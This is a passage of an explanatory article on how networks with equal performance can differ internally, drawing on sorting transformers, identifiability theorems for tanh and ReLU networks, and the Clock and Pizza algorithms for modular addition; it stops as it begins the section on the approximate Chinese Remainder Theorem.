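# Same Performance, Different Mechanism: What Training Leaves Open About the Inside of a Neural Network

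## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers automatically until the program does well on a set of examples. Because training measures only the results, two networks can finish with the same score but reach their answers in different ways. How often this happens, and how fundamental the differences are, determines how much we can infer about the inside of a network from its performance.

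*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example. The study used two-layer transformers, small versions of the type of network behind today's language models. Each layer has an attention component, through which every position in a sequence draws information from earlier positions, followed by a small block that processes each position separately. The input was a list of 16 different whole numbers in random order, and the network had to output them one by one, from smallest to largest.

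The trained networks sorted with 100% accuracy. Gatmiry and colleagues then switched off the second attention layer in each one (an ablation) and tested it again. Some networks still sorted perfectly, but accuracy in the rest fell to almost zero. Switching off the first attention layer made all of them fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call the networks that can sort without the second layer "single-stage" and the ones that need it "two-stage". All the networks had trained on the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

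In a single-stage network, the one working attention layer spreads its weight over a few numbers slightly above the one just written, about 3.6 on average, and the rest of the network seems to pick the right one from that shortlist. In a two-stage network, both attention layers are narrower, at about 1.5 numbers each. The first layer mostly handles cases where the next number is very close. When it is further away, the second layer takes over and the first appears to supply an upper bound, leaving only the numbers between the current one and that bound to search. Interventions on the first layer provide further evidence for the upper bound, but the shortlist is still a hypothesis.

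Single-stage networks fail as lists grow because they cannot reliably sort runs of consecutive numbers, while two-stage networks still sort almost perfectly. Longer lists have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. When K numbers come from the range 1 to N, the average gap in the sorted list is (N+1)/(K+1). With N = 256, that is about 15 for a list of 16 and exactly 1 for a list of all 256 numbers. Single-stage networks have the same weakness at the training length, but the inputs that expose it are extremely rare. In a version trained on lists of 32, single-stage networks got 89% of the positions right on a fully consecutive list and two-stage networks got all of them, but such a list has an expected frequency in training of about 10⁻³⁹.

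It is unclear how far this result extends beyond small networks on a toy task, and part of it is fragile even there. The failure on long lists disappeared when Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads (attention units that work side by side), although with some random seeds the trained network still didn't use its second layer. On a related task, finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage networks handled longer lists better. So networks with different mechanisms may behave the same, and when their behaviour does differ, the simpler mechanism may perform better or worse.

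If training selects only for performance, and both sorters perform perfectly on the task they trained on, then something other than performance determined which one resulted. What was it, and how much does performance determine about the inside of a network?

### The vocabulary of training

The adjustable numbers are the network's *parameters*, or weights, and θ stands for the whole list. The *loss*, L(θ), is a single number for how badly the network does. For the sorters it is cross-entropy: the network assigns a probability to each possible next number, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct one. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69; at 0.999 the loss is 0.001. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps:

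θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gatmiry and colleagues ran a common refinement of this rule for 60,000 steps, using 4,096 new lists at each step.

This loss depends on θ only through the probabilities that the network outputs. The formula has no term for which layer did the work. (Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, which is already a departure from selecting on performance alone.)

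A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used separate seeds for these two choices. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using every combination of five weight seeds and three data-order seeds in each of 18 configurations.

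Their data also illustrates the difference between *in-distribution* inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different one. Every string in their training set either had both equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and proper nesting, like (()), or had neither. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The OOD strings, such as )(, have equal numbers but bad nesting, so the two rules give opposite answers on them. For the sorters, the OOD inputs are lists longer than 16.

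*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning procedure favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It can come from the architecture, the update rule or the starting point. Gatmiry and colleagues found that, with the task and loss fixed, small changes in the spread of the initial weights greatly changed how many seeds ended up two-stage. When both layers had a spread of 0.01, 26 of 100 seeds did. Raising only the second layer's spread to 0.013 increased the count to 100, while raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero.

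A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. The second attention layer is part of the sorting circuit in a two-stage network but not in a single-stage one.

### Levels of description

Whether two networks "work the same way" depends on how closely one looks. The standard vocabulary for this comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who in 1982 proposed three levels for analysing any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. One of Marr's examples was the cash register, and the sorters can be analysed at the same three levels.

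| Level | Question | A cash register | The sorting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve? | Adding prices, with the same total in any order | Putting numbers in ascending order |
| Algorithmic | With which representations and steps? | Column by column in decimal, or in binary | One attention layer and a shortlist, or two layers that divide the work |
| Implementation | In what physical or numerical form? | Gears or transistors | Particular weights and activations |

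A *mechanism* is the causal process inside a network that turns inputs into outputs, described at a stated level. Unless the level is stated, the claim that two networks share a mechanism is neither definitely true nor definitely false. For example, the single-stage and two-stage sorters are the same at the computational level, at least on the lists they normally receive, but differ at the algorithmic level.

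The algorithmic level is the hard one to describe. Somebody wrote the algorithm for an ordinary program, but a language model's algorithm comes out of training, as Ku and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore have to reconstruct it, and they choose how detailed a description to give. For example, when the next number in order is only one higher, most of the two-stage sorters still get it right without the second attention layer, and a minority do not. Researchers could defensibly call this one algorithm with variations or two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion about whether networks share mechanisms to comparisons that mix levels in this way.

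### Thin evidence and loose constraints

Philosophers of science use the word *underdetermination* when the available evidence does not single out one answer. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces the idea with someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges but leaves open one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, and so on.

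The classic source is Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who wrote around the turn of the twentieth century. He argued that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself, because a prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with background assumptions. When the prediction fails, the failure does not show which of them to give up. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, and they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory had to be replaced. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. Both men also raised a separate worry, that evidence for one theory may support its rivals equally well, much as infinitely many curves pass through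 any finite set of points.

So far the problem has been thin evidence. A bag of fruit has definite contents, but the observer cannot see into it. A loose constraint is a different problem. If a hundred shoppers must each spend exactly $10 on fruit, they will come out with different bags that all meet the constraint. Looking into one bag shows what that shopper bought, but only a further constraint would narrow down what the next shopper could buy.

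Training constrains what a network does but can leave open how it does it. Single-stage and two-stage networks both satisfy the constraint "sort lists of 16 with near-zero loss", and one ablation shows which is which. Loose constraints of this sort are the main subject here. In one respect they are easier to take seriously than the philosophers' cases of underdetermination, where critics have long complained that the rival theories are mostly hypothetical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kitcher asked for an actual rival explanation before giving up any confidence in the existing one. With neural networks, retraining with a new random seed may be enough to produce a rival. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes functional equivalence among independently trained networks as a routine observation, though its own thesis is that such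 networks share a common core.

Evidence is also thin when someone tries to establish which mechanism a given network has. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Quine's idea directly to this problem, since several hypotheses about a network's circuit may explain the same inputs and outputs. Some of these ties between hypotheses may be permanent. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises that possibility with an example from physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. But the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that a tie between theories holds only relative to the instruments and background knowledge of the day. The sorters are a small example in their favour, since a test on random lists of 16 cannot distinguish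 the two types but a test on a longer list can.

A single network may also contain several pathways that are each sufficient to produce the answer, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. Ablating one pathway may then leave the score unchanged because another compensates. An unchanged score therefore shows that the network can do without the ablated pathway, but not that the pathway played no part in producing the answer before the ablation.

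### Selection theorems

Some theorists hope to work out what is inside a well-performing system without examining its internals. John Wentworth named this line of work and set out a programme for it in *Selection Theorems* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. A *selection theorem* shows that systems selected for good performance in some broad class of environments must have, or will tend to have, a certain structure. The selection can happen through natural selection, the training of a network or the market. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a later introduction, adds the case of a researcher who scraps some designs and keeps others.

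Wentworth's own interest was in agents. He wanted to know what kind of thing a goal or a model of the world is, which data structures could represent it, and how the parts connect. He called the answer the agent's "type signature". The best-known results he counts as selection theorems are the coherence theorems, which imply that an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if no other strategy dominates its own. He also thought selection theorems could help with interpretability. At present, researchers who have worked to understand one network have to redo much of that work for the next. If a theorem tied a structure to features of the environment, researchers who found the structure in one network could infer those features and then predict the same structure in another network, even one with a different architecture.

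Selection theorems apply widely because they depend on the measure of performance and not on the details of the optimisation process. DragonGod, a pseudonymous reviewer of Wentworth's post, compared them to results in the theory of algorithms, using sorting as the example. A list of n different numbers can arrive in n! orders, and each comparison of two numbers has two possible outcomes, so any procedure that sorts by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 45 for 16 numbers. This bound holds for any such procedure, however it is programmed and whatever machine runs it.

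This invites a simple inference:

1. Any system that performs well in environments of type E has structure S.
2. This network performs well in environments of type E.
3. Therefore this network has structure S.

This argument is attractive because researchers can check its second premise, that the network performs well, from outside. *General agents contain world models* (2025) emphasizes this advantage, assuming a measurable level of competence and deriving the existence of a world model from it. The first premise, that good performance requires the structure, is harder to defend because several mechanisms can perform equally well. Good performance cannot imply a structure that some good performers lack, as the single-stage sorters lack a working second stage. A theorem of this form can therefore establish only what all good performers have in common, unless it also assumes something beyond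 the score, such as a limit on network size or a fact about how training searches.

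## Three degrees of equal performance

What all good performers have in common depends on what counts as performing equally well. Write f_θ(x) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Two networks θ and θ′ can match in three senses, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. *Equal training loss*: they have the same average loss on the finite set of examples in the training data.
2. *Equal expected loss*: they have the same average loss over the whole distribution that the examples came from, including whatever the sample happened to miss.
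3. *Equal function*: f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every possible input x, whether or not the training source could ever produce it.

Equal training loss leaves the most room for difference. A network that has memorised its examples can match the training loss of one that has found the rule behind them, yet perform differently on fresh examples. Equal expected loss excludes that case, but it is an average, so two classifiers that each get 5% of inputs wrong may fail on different inputs. At the lowest possible squared error or cross-entropy, two networks must agree on practically everything the source produces, because only one output per input achieves the minimum. They can still disagree on inputs that the source never produces, or produces so rarely that they hardly affect the average, like the fully consecutive lists that the single-stage sorters get wrong. Networks with equal functions give the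 same output for every input, so they can differ only internally.

Researchers can measure training loss directly and estimate expected loss from held-out examples. For most networks they cannot check every input, so claims that two networks compute the same function usually rely on a proof or on constructing the networks to do so.

### A rule that the data leave undecided

A model with two weights can show the problem. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose every training input has x₁ = x₂ and the target is x₁. When both inputs equal t, the output is (w₁ + w₂)t and the target is t, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 has zero loss. The weights (1, 0) copy the first number, (0, 1) copy the second, and (0.5, 0.5) take the average.

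Gradient descent picks one of these solutions according to where it starts. With squared error,

L = ½ (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² E[t²]

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = (w₁ + w₂ − 1) E[t²]

where E[t²] is the average of t² over the data. Each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the sum moves to 1 while the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). A run that starts at (0.8, −0.4) has a difference of 1.2 and ends at (1.1, −0.1). On the input (3, 1), the first model outputs 2.0 and the second 3.2. Copying the first number would give 3, so neither run learned the rule that produced the targets.

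If the source produces only equal pairs, the two models have equal expected loss, and a million more examples would not distinguish them. If the source produces an unequal pair once in a thousand draws and the training sample contained none, only their training loss is equal, and training on more data would eventually push both models towards (1, 0).

A small penalty on the squared weights, called weight decay, also removes the difference. It pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so w₁ − w₂ shrinks by a constant factor at every step and both runs end just short of (0.5, 0.5). The penalty makes the answer unique, but that answer is the average, which is still not the rule behind the targets.

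*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) generalizes this example to linear networks with one hidden layer. It divides the input space into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the data but do not matter, and directions in which the data never vary. Changing the network's response along a direction of the third kind does not change its output on any training input. In the example, the data vary along (1, 1) and never along (1, −1), and the second solution is the first plus 0.6 × (1, −1).

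Real data rarely leave a direction completely empty, but they often leave one nearly empty. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) that both data and internal activations tend to lie near a low-dimensional part of the available space. Networks can therefore agree closely on the inputs they receive and differ substantially on others. For example, a unit with no connection to one pixel of an image may recover that pixel's brightness from correlated neighbours. It can do the same job as a connected unit on ordinary images, but the two would respond differently to an image that breaks the correlation.

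### One function, many hidden layers

Two networks can compute x₁ + x₂ exactly in different ways. Network A has two hidden units that hold x₁ and x₂, and its output adds them. Network B has one hidden unit that holds x₁ + x₂, and its output copies it. Both networks give the same output for every input, so no test of behaviour can distinguish them.

But their hidden layers contain different information. Network A's hidden layer still distinguishes the input (3, 1) from (1, 3), while network B's holds 4 for both. To output the difference x₁ − x₂ as well, network A would need only new output weights, while network B would also have to change its first layer. Measures of representational similarity, discussed later, can also rate the two hidden layers as different.

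Braun and colleagues mapped all the solutions of this kind. Their networks compute ŷ = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and W₁x is the hidden layer. With squared error and a wide enough hidden layer, a network reaches the lowest possible training loss exactly when

W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx

where Σ_xx is the average of xxᵀ over the training data and Σ_yx the average of yxᵀ. Only the product W₂W₁ appears in the condition. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged but transforms the hidden layer. To show how much freedom this gives, Braun and colleagues chose an optimal network for a small classification task whose hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant.

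Further requirements narrow the choice, but only some constrain the hidden layer. In the table, X is the matrix of training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

| Quantity the solution minimises, besides the loss | Noise it withstands best | Hidden activations on the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None in particular | Nearly arbitrary |
| ‖W₂W₁‖² | Noise in the inputs | Nearly arbitrary |
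| ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Noise in the weights | Fixed up to rotation and reflection |
| ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Noise in the inputs, and in the weights too if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance | Fixed up to rotation and reflection |

For the sum x₁ + x₂, the squared weights add up to 4 in network A and 3 in network B. Rescaling network B's weights lowers its total to the minimum, 2√2 (about 2.83). A preference for small weights therefore favours a hidden layer that carries only the sum. Good generalisation does not create this preference. Braun and colleagues proved that minimising the error on a second dataset still allows almost any hidden layer.

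Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The network classified handwritten digits, and they reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. This match covers only the training labels. Edits that preserve the function exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weight or duplicating a unit and halving its outgoing weights, were also enough to stop the hidden layer from reflecting the task's structure. But they built these networks by hand. Ordinary training from small initial weights had produced a hidden layer that did reflect the task, so the result shows that other solutions exist, but not that training often finds them.

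### When the function fixes the weights

The freedom to mix hidden units by any matrix Q depends on the units being linear. With curved units it largely disappears. Héctor Sussmann proved this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which squash any number into the range −1 to 1. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for a network with h hidden units:

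f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

The network is *reducible* if at least one of these conditions holds, and *irreducible* otherwise:

- aᵢ = 0 for some unit, which then has no effect on the output;
- bᵢ = 0 for some unit, which then outputs a constant;
- (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) for two different units, which then duplicate each other;
- (bᵢ, cᵢ) = −(bⱼ, cⱼ) for two different units, which then mirror each other.

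A network is irreducible exactly when no network of this type with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Two irreducible networks compute the same function only if reordering units and flipping signs turns one into the other. The sign flips work because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so negating aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together leaves the function unchanged. An irreducible network with ten hidden units has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent weight settings, about 3.7 billion, but they all describe the same computation with the units renumbered or negated.

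Any comparison of two networks' weights has to discount this renumbering. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that performed similarly on the same task but could differ strikingly inside. According to the Kempner Institute's summary, the study compared weights with a distance that ignores the order of the units.

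*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) presents a uniqueness theorem for tanh networks of any depth. If two networks meet three conditions and give the same output on every input, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, up to reordering of units and sign flips. The conditions are that all weights and biases are non-zero, that the biases within a layer have different absolute values, and that the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit is never a fraction of integers with a denominator below a bound that depends on the size of the layer. Almost all settings of the weights satisfy these conditions.

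The proof extends the network's output from real to complex inputs, where tanh has *poles*, points at which it becomes infinite. The poles of a first-layer unit are evenly spaced, and the spacing determines the size of its incoming weight. The poles of the second-layer units accumulate around each of these poles, the third layer's accumulate around those, and so on. The number of levels gives the depth of the network, and the spacing within each level gives the weights.

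Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, treat networks that update in steps:

x(t+1) = Dx(t) + σ(Ax(t) + Bu(t)),  y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x is the state of the units, u the input and y the output. The function σ acts on each unit separately. It must be smooth and odd with a non-zero slope at 0, have infinitely many non-zero derivatives there, and flatten out for large values, as tanh does. D must be diagonal. Every unit must receive some input and feed some output, and no two units can have equal or opposite input weights. Inputs must be able to steer the linear system with matrices A + D and B into any state. If two such networks start from zero and respond identically to every input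 sequence, they are the same up to reordering the units and flipping their signs.

ReLU networks have a different symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which only reordering and rescaling the units preserve the function. Such conditions have to exclude "twin" neurons, much as Sussmann's exclude duplicates. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval, 2021) gives conditions under which a finite set of inputs is enough to distinguish a network's weights from all nearby weights except rescaled copies. On a limited range of inputs, though, a ReLU unit may never switch off. It then acts as a linear unit, and several such units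 can again be mixed without changing the network's outputs on those inputs.

These theorems require outputs that match exactly, which separate training runs hardly ever produce. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) covers outputs that are only close. If the outputs of same-size networks converge to those of an irreducible network, their weights converge to its weights, again up to reordering and sign flips. But this result does not bound how far apart the weights can be for a given difference in outputs, so two networks that agree to three decimal places may still have quite different weights.

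### What spare units allow

The uniqueness fails when a network has more units than it needs. If two tanh units have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so outgoing weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the same function as 5 and −4. This network therefore has a continuous line of equivalents, rather than the finite list that an irreducible network has. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero adds even more freedom, because its incoming weight and bias can take any value.

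A blank unit also lets the weights move between equivalent settings without changing the function. We can copy another unit's incoming weight and bias into the blank unit, gradually shift the outgoing weight across, and then clear the original. Farrugia-Roberts proved that such paths connect any two equivalent settings of a reducible network. If half the hidden units could compute the function, the two settings can be connected by a path of at most seven straight segments.

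Randomly drawn weights give a reducible network with probability zero, so the classical theorems could set this case aside. Farrugia-Roberts objects that training does not draw weights at random and may favour solutions that need few units. If a network is close to a reducible one, one could also change its weights in many of the same ways with little effect on its function. Experiments would have to measure how close trained networks come to being reducible, since his theorems do not establish this.

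Two networks with one hidden layer of tanh units must still have much in common inside if they compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that removes redundant units and puts the rest in a standard order with standard signs. Two networks compute the same function exactly when the algorithm returns the same result for both. Equivalent networks therefore share one core computation and, apart from order and sign, differ only in their redundant units. These units can mislead an observer, because two duplicates with opposite outgoing weights may respond strongly to the input but cancel exactly at the output. His result does not cover the further kinds of redundancy that deeper networks can have, including interactions between layers.

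### A loop and a chain

Two networks may also compute the same function with different wiring. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain, in which signals never return to an earlier unit. From every starting state, the output unit is equally likely in both systems to be on after two updates. In the recurrent network, the input reaches the output through all the other units, while in the chain it follows a single path.

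He and colleagues measured the difference with *integrated information*, a quantity that one contested theory identifies with consciousness and that is zero for a purely feed-forward system. It was 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. They also state a theorem that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with zero integrated information and the same relation between input and output at any chosen delay. The idea is familiar from unrolling, which turns each pass around a loop into another layer.

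Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish the twins, no matter how many trials are run, but recording their interior units can. With a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. This result is compatible with Albertini and Sontag's theorem because the theorem compares recurrent networks of one type over input sequences of every length, while the twin has a different architecture and has to match at only one delay.

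### Two networks that draw the same skull

In these constructions somebody designed the difference, but *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that arose from different searches. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one picture. Since the pixels are the only inputs used, the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. Each hidden unit's activity across the pixels also forms a picture.

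The first network draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing their favourites from sets of 15, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the underlying networks. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layered architecture but new random weights, to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

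In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights, which could change the height of the mouth or make an eye wink in the evolved network but distorted the whole picture in the trained one. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it represents one regularity in separate pieces, and "entangled" because the pieces interfere with one another.

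Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network contains the same tidy features, spread over combinations of units as if by a matrix Q. They looked for such combinations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most, and did not find the tidy features. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how activity is divided among units. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, while the trained one did not. Networks made only of ReLU units gave similar results.

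The comparison is strong evidence that networks computing nearly the same function can be organised very differently inside, but weaker evidence about the cause. It covers three images in detail and relies partly on visual judgement. The evolved network also grew from smaller ancestors, guided by visitors who could change their minds about what they wanted, whereas the trained one began at full size with a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "conventional" gradient descent towards a single objective, and suspect that other methods would produce the same disorder if they pursued one fixed goal.

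Such differences may matter when someone changes the weights again. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to networks that lose an old skill while learning a new one. It is much less certain whether large language models are fractured inside. Kumar and colleagues draw some of their evidence from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly totalled a list of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong for a list of chickens, ducks and geese in all three. This is a small sample from an old model, and it is not a case of equal performance because the model behaved differently on the two lists.

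## What counts as the same algorithm: the case of modular addition

Researchers have debated when two mechanisms count as the same mostly by studying one small task, *modular addition*, which is addition that wraps around at a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 is 11, because 70 − 59 = 11.

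In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Each network receives two numbers, a and b, gives each of the 59 possible answers c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of them and discarded any network that made a mistake on the rest, so the networks they compared give the same answers on practically the whole task.

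### Numbers on a circle

A network first replaces each number by a list of adjustable values, its *embedding*. These values start out random, but in many of the trained networks they end up forming circles. Along two suitable directions, the embedding of a is approximately

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

The whole number k is the *frequency* of the circle. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 58 are in order around the circle, about 6.1° apart. With k = 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. A trained network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

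In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) propose that circles form because the output weights first settle into a plane, and the gradients and weight decay then confine the embeddings to the same plane.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already worked out one algorithm that uses these circles, which Zhong and colleagues call the *Clock*. It adds the two angles. With k = 1, 40 sits at 244.1° and 30 at 183.1°. The angles add up to 427.1°, which is 67.1° after a full turn, and that is the position of 11. The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to use the trigonometric identities

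cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Each term multiplies a value that comes from a by a value that comes from b. Attention can do this, because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on other positions. The network then compares the resulting point with the position of each candidate answer, which gives the score

Q_Clock = cos(w(a+b−c))

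This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer.

The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. The midpoint between them is

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint for 40 and 30 lies at 213.6°, at a distance of 0.86 from the centre. The midpoint for 5 and 6, which also add up to 11, lies at 33.6°, almost on the circle. These directions are exactly opposite, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza.

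The network must still treat the two slices as one answer. It can do so with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If t is the direction of the midpoint, this doubles it to w(a+b), and opposite directions become the same. ReLU units supply the absolute values easily, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), and the algorithm never multiplies a value from a by one from b. The resulting score is

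Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the only difference from the Clock's score. It makes the Pizza algorithm weak on numbers that sit almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is near the centre. On the circle with k = 1, the factor for 0 and 29 is only 0.03. On the circle with k = 2, the same numbers are neighbours and the factor is almost 1, so a network with several circles can use some circles to compensate for the weaknesses of others.

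### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed at a constant, so that the attention could only add the two embeddings. They derived two measurements from the formulas.

*Gradient symmetricity* is the cosine similarity between the gradients of an output score with respect to the two input embeddings, averaged over a sample of inputs and answers. In the Pizza algorithm, the embeddings matter only through their sum, so a small change to either one affects the score in the same way. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

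*Distance irrelevance* is the typical spread of the correct answer's output score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by that score's spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the score, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
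| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only the six largest directions of the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with constant attention runs the Pizza algorithm and the standard one runs the Clock. When they reduced the first network's embeddings to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance across all its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. This network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

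The evidence is stronger for the Pizza than for the Clock. For the pure Clock formula, the similarity between the two gradients is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero over all pairs. The standard network's 33% rules out a pure Pizza but is also well above the zero expected from a pure Clock.

Even the label "Pizza" covers a range of circuits. Zhong and colleagues proved that the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) appears in any linear combination of the two circular embeddings that gives a and b the same weights. They therefore defined the algorithm by its pattern of scores rather than by the circuit that produces it. In one network they traced weight by weight, 44 hidden units served a single circle, while their simplest version of the algorithm needs four absolute values, or eight ReLU units.

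### What the architecture settles and what the seed settles

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two architectures. They replaced the attention matrix M by

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones and the *attention rate* α runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (standard attention). Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, low rates gave Pizzas and high rates gave Clocks, with a clear switch in between. Wider networks switched at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight remains a single number however wide the network is.

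Most of the difference between Clock and Pizza therefore comes from the architecture, whereas the single-stage and two-stage sorters all had the same architecture. The seed's effect is harder to isolate, since each run in the main survey had its own attention rate as well as its own random start. But when Zhong and colleagues trained networks of width 1,024 with standard attention, they got a Pizza after several tries, so the seed can probably change which algorithm a network learns. The initial weights may also influence which frequencies a network ends up with. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that a network's main circles are already present in some form at the start and that training develops them.

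Some networks seem to fall between the two types, perhaps with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In one run with standard attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then gradually disappeared.

The survey's distinction between Clock and Pizza also covers only a minority of the networks that solved the task. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

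### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* replied that, at a more abstract level of description, all these networks carry out the same algorithm, which it calls the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*.

The exact theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. Suppose an answer modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on meet the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on meet the second. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10, so that is the answer. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed step.

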